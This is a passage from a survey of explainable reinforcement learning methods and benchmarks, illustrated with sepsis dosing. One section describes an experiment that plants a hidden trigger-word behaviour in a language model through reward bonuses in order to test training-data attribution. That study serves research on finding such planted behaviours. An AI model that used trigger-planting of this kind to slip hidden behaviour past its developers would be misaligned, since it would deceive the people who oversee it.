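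Removing one cluster at a time can also miss clusters that matter. If two clusters each contain enough evidence for a dose, removing either one leaves the dose unchanged, so the method attributes the dose to neither. It can also attribute a dose to a cluster that had no effect, because retraining itself involves chance. Suppose that retraining on the same data with a new random seed changes a given dose 5% of the time. With ten clusters, there is a 40% chance that at least one retrained policy changes the dose because of the seed alone. Researchers should therefore retrain several times on the full data, and also after removing random sets of trajectories as large as each cluster.

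Even a well-controlled result shows only how the learning algorithm responds to different data, not how the trained network turns a blood pressure of 58 into a dose.

### Shorter segments and several objectives

A hospital stay can include aggressive treatment on the first day and cautious treatment on the second, and attributing decisions to whole trajectories can't separate the two. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) attribute decisions to shorter segments instead. Their network reads sequences of up to 60 states and actions and assigns each step a code from a set of 16 or 128. They connect the codes in a graph based on how often one follows another and how far apart their embeddings are, then divide the graph into behaviours. This produced ten behaviours for HalfCheetah, such as leaping and falling, and ten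 for the submarine game Seaquest, such as refilling oxygen.

The method then trains an imitation model on each behaviour's segments and attributes the policy's action to the behaviour whose model predicts the most similar action. This avoids retraining the policy, but it measures how similar the actions are, not how much the segments influenced the policy. If the models for two behaviours predict nearly the same dose, a tiny difference determines the attribution, and removing the chosen behaviour's segments from the training data might not change the policy at all.

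The evidence is mostly visual. Rishav and colleagues report high accuracy but give no figure. They tuned the graph so that people could interpret the resulting groups, but three of the ten Seaquest groups still have the same label, "exploration variety". The printed formula for the graph adds the distance between two codes to the strength of their connection, which would link dissimilar codes more strongly, the opposite of the stated aim. The researchers acknowledge that frequent or noisy transitions blur the segments, as happened with HalfCheetah.

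In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) return to retraining, applying it to policies that balance two objectives according to weights set by the user. They run the trained policy in a simulator for 25 episodes at each setting of the weights, cut the runs into 20-step segments and cluster the segments. They then train a smaller stand-in policy on all the segments, and another for each cluster with that cluster left out. They measure how leaving out each cluster changes the return on each objective, rather than explaining a single decision. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah with equal weights on speed and saving energy.

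| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In videos of cluster 0, the robot takes small, slow hops, so it makes sense that the policy runs faster without them. Clusters 1 and 2 both contain long, fast strides. Removing cluster 2 slowed the robot as expected, but removing cluster 1 made it 24% faster, which the videos do not explain.

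Rajapakse and colleagues rank clusters by the difference between the weighted changes in the two returns. They leave the weights out of their HalfCheetah figures but include them for the other two robots. The highest HalfCheetah score should therefore be 0.244, not 0.488, which matters when comparing robots.

A more serious problem is that the stand-in can differ from the policy it represents. For a swimming robot with a 25% weight on speed, the original policy had a speed return of 51.3 and the stand-in 69.8. That gap of 18.5 is almost as large as the biggest effect of removing any cluster, 19.5. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and the burden of training a policy for every cluster. A hospital could cluster its logged stays instead of simulated runs, but it would have to estimate every return by off-policy evaluation, whose errors could easily exceed the differences between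 clusters.

### A controller that decides from recorded examples

*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded cases to determine which action the controller takes, whereas Matsson and Johansson's prototypes help researchers evaluate a policy.

Before making any decisions, a network learns to convert each recorded observation, action and history into a list of numbers $b$, from which a linear function predicts the return from that step onwards. The controller then handles each new decision as follows:

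1. It draws candidate actions at random, usually 100, and computes $b$ for each.
2. For each candidate, it finds a small group of recorded steps whose lists surround the candidate's.
3. It finds weights $w_c$ that add up to 1 and reproduce the candidate's list as closely as possible.
4. It estimates the candidate's value as $\hat v = \sum_c w_c v_c$, where $v_c$ is the recorded return of example $c$.
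5. It discards the half of the candidates whose lists it reproduced least accurately, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

Suppose three recorded steps support a dose, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two patients survived and the third died. On the sepsis scale, the estimate is 50 + 30 - 20 = 60, which corresponds to a survival rate of 80%. A physician could look up all three charts. With only 25 dose pairs, the controller could consider every pair instead of drawing candidates at random.

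Sun and colleagues tested the controller by having it stabilise a pendulum whose physical properties vary between trajectories. The table gives average returns over eight runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based controller | -1.39 | -1.25 | -0.60 |
| Planning with a learned model | -1.50 | -1.34 | -1.41 |
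| Model-free reinforcement learning | -4.10 | -11.95 | -15.27 |
| Imitation | -423 | -225 | -127 |
| Single nearest neighbour | -557 | -690 | -513 |
| Several nearest neighbours | -849 | -671 | -646 |

The controller matched the best black-box method, while simply copying similar cases failed. Sun and colleagues call 100,000 steps a "low-data" setting, but many hospital datasets are smaller.

The controller had to discard poorly supported actions to perform well, because of the same overestimation problem that affects offline Q-learning. In the test with 300,000 steps, the return was -1.25 when the controller kept the best-supported half of the candidate actions, -503 when it kept 90%, and -853 when it kept them all.

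In a maze experiment by Sun and colleagues, the data came from four experts, none of whom had travelled the whole route from start to goal. The controller combined their routes, and the researchers could see which experts' trajectories it was using at each point.

They also tested an imitation version on records of more than 6,000 patients on a general ward, where the decision was whether to use an oxygen device. It predicted clinicians' choices about as well as a neural network and better than a linear model or nearest neighbours, but the test did not measure benefit to patients.

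The example-based controller gives more faithful explanations, because the weights and returns it displays are the numbers that determine its choice. But the network that decides which cases are similar is still uninterpretable. A physician can see that the case of a 70-year-old with kidney failure supports the dose, but can't find out why the network treats her case as similar.

### A sepsis pipeline with written reasons

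*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, January 2026) combines several kinds of explanation in one system. The data come from MIMIC-III and from eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals. The system chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids and vasopressors together.

It first assigns new patients to clusters and labels each cluster low, intermediate or high risk according to how many of its patients died. Only patients at intermediate risk and those with earlier records go on to the treatment model. Some of the results are odd. The rules allow mortality of up to 40% in the low-risk category, for which the paper says no intervention is needed. Dozens of clusters have a mortality of exactly 100%, possibly because the features reflect what happened after admission, such as the length of the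 record.

Fluids and vasopressors are rare in the data, so two generative models add synthetic transitions. The policy network then learns by advantage-weighted regression, with an attention layer that weights some of the 30 features more than others. The reward at each step adds 0.3 for adequate blood pressure, 0.3 for adequate oxygen and 0.2 for low lactate, and subtracts 1 if the patient dies within 48 hours.

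Two further models, XGBoost and TabNet, learn to predict what clinicians do. Under the detailed rule, if either model gives fluids or vasopressors a probability above a threshold, the system recommends that treatment whatever the policy network chose. Otherwise, it follows the policy network. An overview of the system describes the final recommendation differently, as a blend of the policy network and XGBoost.

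The system agreed with the recorded treatment 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the policy network alone and 60% for BCQ. Much of its agreement on fluids comes from the models of clinicians. The policy network's recommendations of fluids matched the record in only 5% of cases, compared with 38% for XGBoost, 48% for TabNet and 50% for the whole system. Kumar, Saran and colleagues report no off-policy evaluation, so the results do not show whether patients would do better under the system's recommendations.

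After the system chooses a treatment, a program looks up relevant passages in a sepsis knowledge base. A language model then writes a justification based on these passages, the patient's state and the chosen treatment. In one of the two published examples, the reason given for vasopressor therapy is persistently low blood pressure and high lactate.

| Part | Role in the choice of treatment | What it explains |
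|---|---|---|
| Risk clusters | Decide who gets a recommendation | The patient's risk group, but not the treatment |
| Synthetic transitions | Help train the policy network | Nothing, and they lead to no real chart |
| Attention weights | Belong to the policy network's calculation | At most, which features the policy network emphasised |
| XGBoost and TabNet | Can override the policy network | Nothing without further analysis, since both are too complex to read |
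| Written rationale | None | Medical reasons that might support the treatment |

The attention weights can mislead when XGBoost or TabNet overrides the policy network, because they describe a calculation that did not determine the recommendation. The written rationale has the same weakness as the one in the system by Pei and colleagues, because the language model writes it after the decision. It could cite low blood pressure as the reason for a dose even if the policy network responded mainly to the time since admission.

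Another reason for doubt is the language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words and which the paper gives as 4.7. If that is not a misprint, a word that the model rates 100 times as likely as another would come up only about 2.7 times as often. The model could give quite different reasons for the same patient and treatment on each run.

### When an explanation looks right but isn't faithful

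Attention weights resemble saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain game-playing agents. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental evidence.

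Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map can highlight the tunnel brightly, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If it has, moving the tunnel sideways should also move the highlight. They used a version of the game in which they could rearrange the bricks, ball and paddle. When they mirrored the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, the highlight did not reappear around the tunnel in the same way.

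The map may still have correctly shown which pixels affected the network. The mistake was to infer from those pixels that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, each stated so that an experiment could refute it.

For sepsis, heavy attention on blood pressure suggests that lower pressure may lead the policy network to recommend vasopressors. Researchers can test this hypothesis by lowering the pressure in a patient's record and checking whether the recommendation changes. They should change related measurements too, because a mean pressure of 50 alongside a normal systolic pressure would not occur in a real patient. Atrey and colleagues similarly object that blurring pixels creates images the game could never produce.

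Attribution to training data needs controls as well. In the October preprint *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tests such attribution on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by online reinforcement learning in which it generated groups of responses and received rewards for them. Nautiyal planted a known cause by giving a bonus to some early responses that contained a nonsense word. The model then learned to produce that word whenever a prompt contained a second nonsense word.

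Retraining for every response would take a great deal of computation, so the usual attribution methods compare gradients, the changes each response makes to the network during training. Nautiyal ranked the responses by how closely their gradients matched the planted behaviour. In three training runs, 38% to 42% of the top-ranked responses were among the true causes, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient alone, with no information about the behaviour, scored 39% to 42%.

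This happened because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group. The bonus created such differences, so steps with boosted responses had larger gradients. Among the early steps where training had taken place, every method scored about the same as chance. All the responses in a step shared one gradient, so this test could not have told them apart anyway.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. Fluency, measured as the probability the model assigned to its own text, now identified the planted behaviour at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for fluency, the gradient method's results depended on the sample. For one model, it scored 0.62 on one set of generated responses and 0.53 on another, where 0.5 is chance.

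These results come from one small model and one online algorithm, so they don't show that trajectory attribution fails offline. One experiment supports retraining. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the boosted responses and retraining lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. In the sepsis case, a cluster could similarly change the dose because it is large or contains extreme cases. The random removals described earlier would detect an effect caused by size alone.

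### What bad records do to explanations by example

A wrong record affects the example-based controller directly, because the record's return enters the weighted sum. Suppose the third patient in the earlier example actually survived, but a clerk recorded a death. Correcting the record would raise the dose's estimated return from 60 to 100, equivalent to raising survival from 80% to 100%. In a tree leaf with 200 patients, the same correction would raise the survival rate by half a percentage point.

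Correct records can mislead too, because so few of them support each estimate. If five equally weighted patients support each dose pair and 86% of all patients survive, all five will survive 47% of the time, even if the dose has no effect. About 12 of the 25 pairs would then appear to guarantee survival, and the controller would have no good basis for choosing among them. Sun and colleagues' derivation does not cover this case because it treats each recorded return as equal to the network's prediction for that step, which is nearly true for a pendulum but not for a patient who either lives or dies. For complex tasks, they allow learned Q-values to replace returns. This would reduce the noise, but the physician would then see estimates beside the charts instead of outcomes.

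Looking at the charts helps to find some errors. Gottesman and colleagues showed influential records to a physician, who recognised a wrong time stamp and a doubtful blood pressure reading. A wrongly recorded death is harder to spot, since many deaths in intensive care have no single obvious cause. Duplicated records are also easy to miss. When Sun and colleagues repeated one expert's trajectories up to four times in their maze experiment, the controller took that expert's route more often. They did this to show that users can adjust the controller, but a faulty database export could duplicate records by accident and have the same effect.

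The result of trajectory attribution depends on whether the errors are concentrated in one cluster. If one ward recorded vasopressor rates in the wrong unit and its patients form a cluster, removing that cluster may change the dose, and the charts will show the odd rates. If the same errors are spread over every cluster, removing any one cluster leaves most of them in place. The decision may then appear not to depend on any particular cluster, even though the bad records caused it.

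A simple way to check the example-based controller is to delete the cited records one at a time and recompute the recommended dose. If the dose often changes, it depends on individual patients, and someone should verify those patients' charts before anyone relies on the recommendation.

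## Adding interpretability tests to a benchmark

Some interpretability tests suit only one kind of policy, such as deleting the records that an example-based controller cites or counting the leaves of a decision tree. A benchmark has to give every method the same tests to show whether a ten-leaf tree, a formula or an explained network is most useful to the people reading it. D4RL and NeoRL score policies by return alone, so a policy that fits on one page gets no credit over an ensemble of 1,000 trees with the same return.

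### Two kinds of benchmark

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) proposed two kinds of benchmark in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (not Saulières's survey of the same name). A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one form, such as decision trees, on standard tasks with common metrics. An objective-based benchmark accepts any form of explanation for a given task and scores it on qualities such as how well it helps users predict the system's behaviour. A hospital could use a type-based benchmark to find the best method for fitting an eight-leaf tree, and an objective-based one to choose between giving staff a tree and giving them a network accompanied by similar patients' charts.

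Milani and colleagues want type-based benchmarks to include simple tasks whose best policy can be written as a decision tree. The four-cell grid is such a task, because a tree with one question is enough to represent its best policy.

Both kinds of benchmark also need human readers. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a later count of 16 in 74, about the same share.

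### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is close to a type-based benchmark for explanations that rank a network's inputs by importance. Four of its six games have numerical inputs (a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs, Lunar Lander, pole balancing and Flappy Bird), and the other two, Breakout and Pong, use screen images. Each game comes with a trained network and a dataset of the network's decisions. The datasets range from 3,776 state-action pairs for Breakout to 219,392 for Lunar Lander.

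Several of the explainers estimate Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. Suppose a network assigns a vasopressor a probability of 20% when it has neither blood pressure nor lactate, 50% with pressure alone, 30% with lactate alone and 70% with both. Pressure adds 30 percentage points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. Lactate's is 15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 50 points.

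The benchmark has five metrics:

- AIM replaces the most important inputs with zero and measures how often the action stays the same. A low score is good.
- AUM does the same to the least important inputs, so a high score is good.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the most important inputs and measures the average change in the network's output, $\mathbb{E}[|f(x)-f(x')|]$. A high score is good.
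- PGU does this to the least important inputs, and a low score is good.
- RIS, for relative input stability, divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs. If a 1% change in the input changes the importance values by 5%, the ratio is 5. A low score is good.

The table shows the results for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly.

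| Explainer | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | 2.623 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 2.800 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 | 2.871 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 4.878 |
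| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 6.408 |

TabularSHAP ranks first on AIM and AUM but fifth on PGI and PGU, and the reverse is true of TabularLIME. All four metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, so a single faithfulness score would depend heavily on which pair a benchmark used. Xiong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the noise-based metrics, PGI and PGU, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. Discounting those metrics favors TabularSHAP, which they developed.

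AIM and AUM set inputs to zero, which is itself a meaningful value. In Lunar Lander, a height and speed of zero describe a craft at rest on the pad, and in sepsis a blood pressure of zero describes a dead patient. Replacing an input with a value from a similar recorded state would be a better test. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the inputs by both signed and absolute importance, and reported whichever result was better. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive values, so their two rankings are identical and they don't benefit from this choice.

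Still, the metrics can expose bad explanations. On Flappy Bird, six of the seven explainers had a higher AIM than AUM, which means zeroing the "unimportant" inputs changed the action more than zeroing the "important" ones.

XRL-Bench leaves out human evaluation. Xiong and colleagues argue that the results of human evaluation depend on the testers' skill, that people favour simple and persuasive explanations, and that studies are expensive. These are good reasons not to rely on people's opinions of an explanation, but weaker reasons not to test what people can do with one.

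### Translating policies into a common language

XRL-Bench can't compare a tree with a formula, because neither needs a ranking of its inputs. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compare different forms by first writing every policy as a plain Python program with each calculation spelled out, which they call unfolding. They then measure each program on the same type of processor. The time it takes to choose an action stands for the work of following one decision, and its size in bytes stands for the work of reading the whole policy.

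One of their examples controls the mountain car. From the position $p$ and velocity $v$, it calculates a score for each action and takes the highest:

```
push left:   0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
no push:    -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630
push right: -0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

At a position of -0.5 and a velocity of 0.02, the scores are -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At a velocity of -0.02 it pushes left. In both cases it pushes the way it is already moving, which is the rule Hein and colleagues' shortest formula expresses directly. To work this out from the program, a reader has to do six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

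Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 policies from 15 classes: linear policies, small neural networks, ordinary trees, and trees that split on weighted sums of features, in several sizes. About 35,000 were for simple control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games with named objects as inputs. For the control problems, they measured each policy both as a program and in its original form, which calls a software library. In the original form, policies of the same class got almost the same scores however many parameters they had. These scores mostly reflect the library, so a tree with hundreds of nodes would appear about as readable as one with ten.

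When the programs were unfolded, the conclusions were similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than linear models or neural networks. No policy class had the best trade-off between readability and return on every task. Small neural networks tended to get the highest returns on the control problems, and trees on the Atari games. The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on the control problems, but on average scored well below them on the robots and Atari games.

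The two measurements are useful together because policies of similar size can require different amounts of work per decision. A chain of if-then rules with 32 outcomes is about as long as a balanced tree with 32 leaves, but if all outcomes are equally common, a decision takes 16.5 checks on average with the chain and five with the tree.

### What people can do with an explanation

Unfolding doesn't require a user study, but it also doesn't show whether anyone understands the program. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes tasks with right and wrong answers instead of questions about satisfaction. A reader can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find a change to the situation that would make it act differently. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but readers can sometimes guess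 it, and single actions reveal little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. Finding a change suits trees well, because a reader can work through the tree again with different values.

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. For each of four kinds of explanation, 100 participants answered four questions with four options each.

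| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 | – |

People felt they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were little better than chance. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. This casts doubt on the clinicians' ratings of POETREE and INTERPOLE, which measured only how well the clinicians felt they understood a model. However, the participants in this study were members of the public, and some said the instructions confused them.

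The forecasts also show how a test can give away its answer. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign. They correctly identified this agent 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals.

Explanations can help people predict an agent's actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With the proposed explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times those in the three comparison conditions, one of which had no explanation.

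In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a task closer to how people would use a readable policy. They asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would take in four Ms. Pacman situations, and measured accuracy, time and trust. But the published tree first tests feature 13, which is missing from the values listed for the four questions, so participants apparently needed a different tree or more information. The features are also unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a person could trace every branch correctly without learning anything about ghosts or dots.

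Studies in which people correct a policy are harder to find. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) comes close, reporting a randomised study in which 70 people tried to identify why an agent had failed, 37 with explanations and 33 without. Xiong and colleagues describe a repair in a commercial fighting game, where bots kept making a second ordinary attack when an expert would have used a special skill. TabularSHAP showed that the main reason was an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers then found a programming error that treated the bot as off the ground after an attack, and once they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence. This is a single success reported by the method's developers, without a comparison group, but it tests whether an explanation is useful in practice.

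### A procedure for extending a benchmark

The following procedure is new and draws on the methods and failures discussed so far. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Publish a dictionary of features. It should give each feature's name, unit and time span, say when the value becomes available and how missing values are filled, and describe each action in real units. If a neural network calculates a feature, the network counts as part of the policy.
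2. Include at least one task with a known small optimal policy. The one-question grid is enough to catch basic failures. A harder task could come from ICU-Sepsis, if a solver can prove which tree of a given size is best.
3. Report return at several size limits, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves, together with the return of the unrestricted network, a tree that imitates usual practice, and a random policy. Give both the total size and the average number of operations per decision. With logged data, every return needs an effective sample size.
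4. Repeat the test with graded noise and hidden features. Add noise at one and two times the level of the real sensors, then hide important features one at a time. Run the original policy on the degraded inputs first, then refit it to degraded data. The first run measures what happens when a sensor gets worse, and the second measures how well the method learns from poor records.
5. Refit the policy to resampled trajectories and report how often the refitted policies recommend the same action, as well as how often they use the same first split. A policy that always gives the same dose is perfectly stable, so stability means little without return.
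6. Test faithfulness. A tree that makes the decisions needs only a check that the printed tree is the one that earned the score. For a post-hoc explanation, report agreement with the network and the return lost where they disagree. Change the supposedly important inputs to realistic values, and include a random ranking as a control.
7. Set tasks for human readers who resemble the intended users. They should predict actions for new cases, find a change that would alter an action, and repair a policy with a planted fault, such as two swapped doses. In a simulator, the organisers can then measure the return of the repaired policy. One group should work without an explanation and another with an explanation of a different policy.

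If a policy gives no vasopressor in 80% of states, a reader who always answers "none" in the human tasks scores 80%. Half of the cases should therefore be ones where the policy gives a vasopressor. Four questions per person are also too few to judge an individual, since someone guessing among four options would get at least three right about 5% of the time.

### Two sample entries

The clinical entry below uses the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort of Matsson, Litman and Johansson and their policy of always giving the most common treatment. The simulated entry, for Lunar Lander, combines results from Xiong and colleagues and from Qian and colleagues, who trained separate networks, so it describes a task rather than a single policy. PPO and DQN are the algorithms that trained the networks. A dash marks something that none of these studies measured.

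| Test | Sepsis records | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Clinical measurements and earlier treatment | Position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and contact of each leg: 8 inputs |
| Actions | 25 dose pairs | No engine, left, main or right engine |
| Known small optimal policy | – | – |
| Return of a readable policy | 74.1 for trees of up to nine levels, effective sample size 64 | Full tree keeps 81.8% of a PPO network's return and 45.6% of a DQN network's |
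| Baselines | Physicians 71.6, random dosing 97.9 | Logistic regression keeps 99.1% (PPO) and 198.4% (DQN) |
| Return at several size limits | – | – |
| Return with added noise | – | – |
| Return with hidden features | – | – |
| Stability across resampled data | Estimated return between 66.8 and 82.9 in the middle half of 50 splits; agreement between trees – | – |
| Faithfulness | Complete if the tree itself sets the doses | Tree matches 78.0% of the DQN network's actions; best AIM 0.116 and AUM 0.693 |
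| Predictions by human readers | – | – |
| Repairs by human readers | – | – |

The sepsis entry would be hard to complete, because its returns are only estimates. Filling in most of the blanks for Lunar Lander takes only computing time. Kohler and colleagues have released measurements for all their distilled policies, which may help with the size limits.

The Lunar Lander results also show why a benchmark should measure both faithfulness and return. The tree matched the DQN network's actions more often than logistic regression did (78.0% against 73.0%), but it kept less than half of the network's return, while logistic regression nearly doubled it. A hospital would therefore prefer the tree for understanding the network and logistic regression for a good readable policy. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to three levels but report scores for the full trees, so the printed policy is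 not the one that earned the reported return.

### Is size a poor measure of understanding?

A short policy can still be hard to understand if its inputs have no clear meaning. Replacing "mean blood pressure, mmHg" with "s[3]" would make the policy shorter but harder to understand. Researchers can also move the complexity into the features, as in the Ms. Pacman trees in *ReShap*, whose 16 inputs all come from a convolutional network.

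Writing out the calculation of every feature along with the policy would expose the hidden network. Giving all programs the same published feature names would remove the reward for short labels. Neither change accounts for how familiar the features are to the reader. A physician may find a long rule based on a standard clinical score easier to understand than a short one that combines unfamiliar ratios, and an engineer may find the opposite.

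A size limit is still useful because it can rule out unreadable policies with little effort before a user study. Nobody can check 64,000 leaves in an afternoon, whatever they contain. Organisers could then test readers at two or three sizes on each task. If accuracy stays level from 8 to 32 leaves and falls at 64, they have a reason to set the limit at 32 for those readers. Without such data, they can claim that 8 leaves are shorter than 16, but not that they are more interpretable.

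### Can researchers game the metrics?

Researchers can optimise for any published metric, and several of these are easy to game. An explainer that gives every state the same ranking gets a perfect stability score. A network that always takes the same action is easy to imitate. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pacman networks chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it completely. They rightly treat that result as uninformative, but an average over many tasks could hide it.

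Replacing human readers with language models would make testing cheaper but create another loophole. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulated readers can answer without using the explanations. A model trained on many medical textbooks might correctly predict a vasopressor from the patient's blood pressure alone, even if the explanation is useless. Giving the model an explanation with two doses swapped would reveal this, because a reader who relies on the explanation should then make the corresponding mistakes. The same control works for physicians, who also know the usual dose.

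Reporting the metrics separately makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one often hurts another. For example, a constant policy is stable and easy to predict, but it earns a poor return on any task worth including. Organisers should also fix the masking values, the size limits and the ranking rule before anyone submits a method, to prevent the kind of choice between two results that XRL-Bench allowed. Researchers would still tune their methods to the published tasks, even unintentionally, so organisers should keep at least one task secret until submissions close and test it with readers who have not taken part before.
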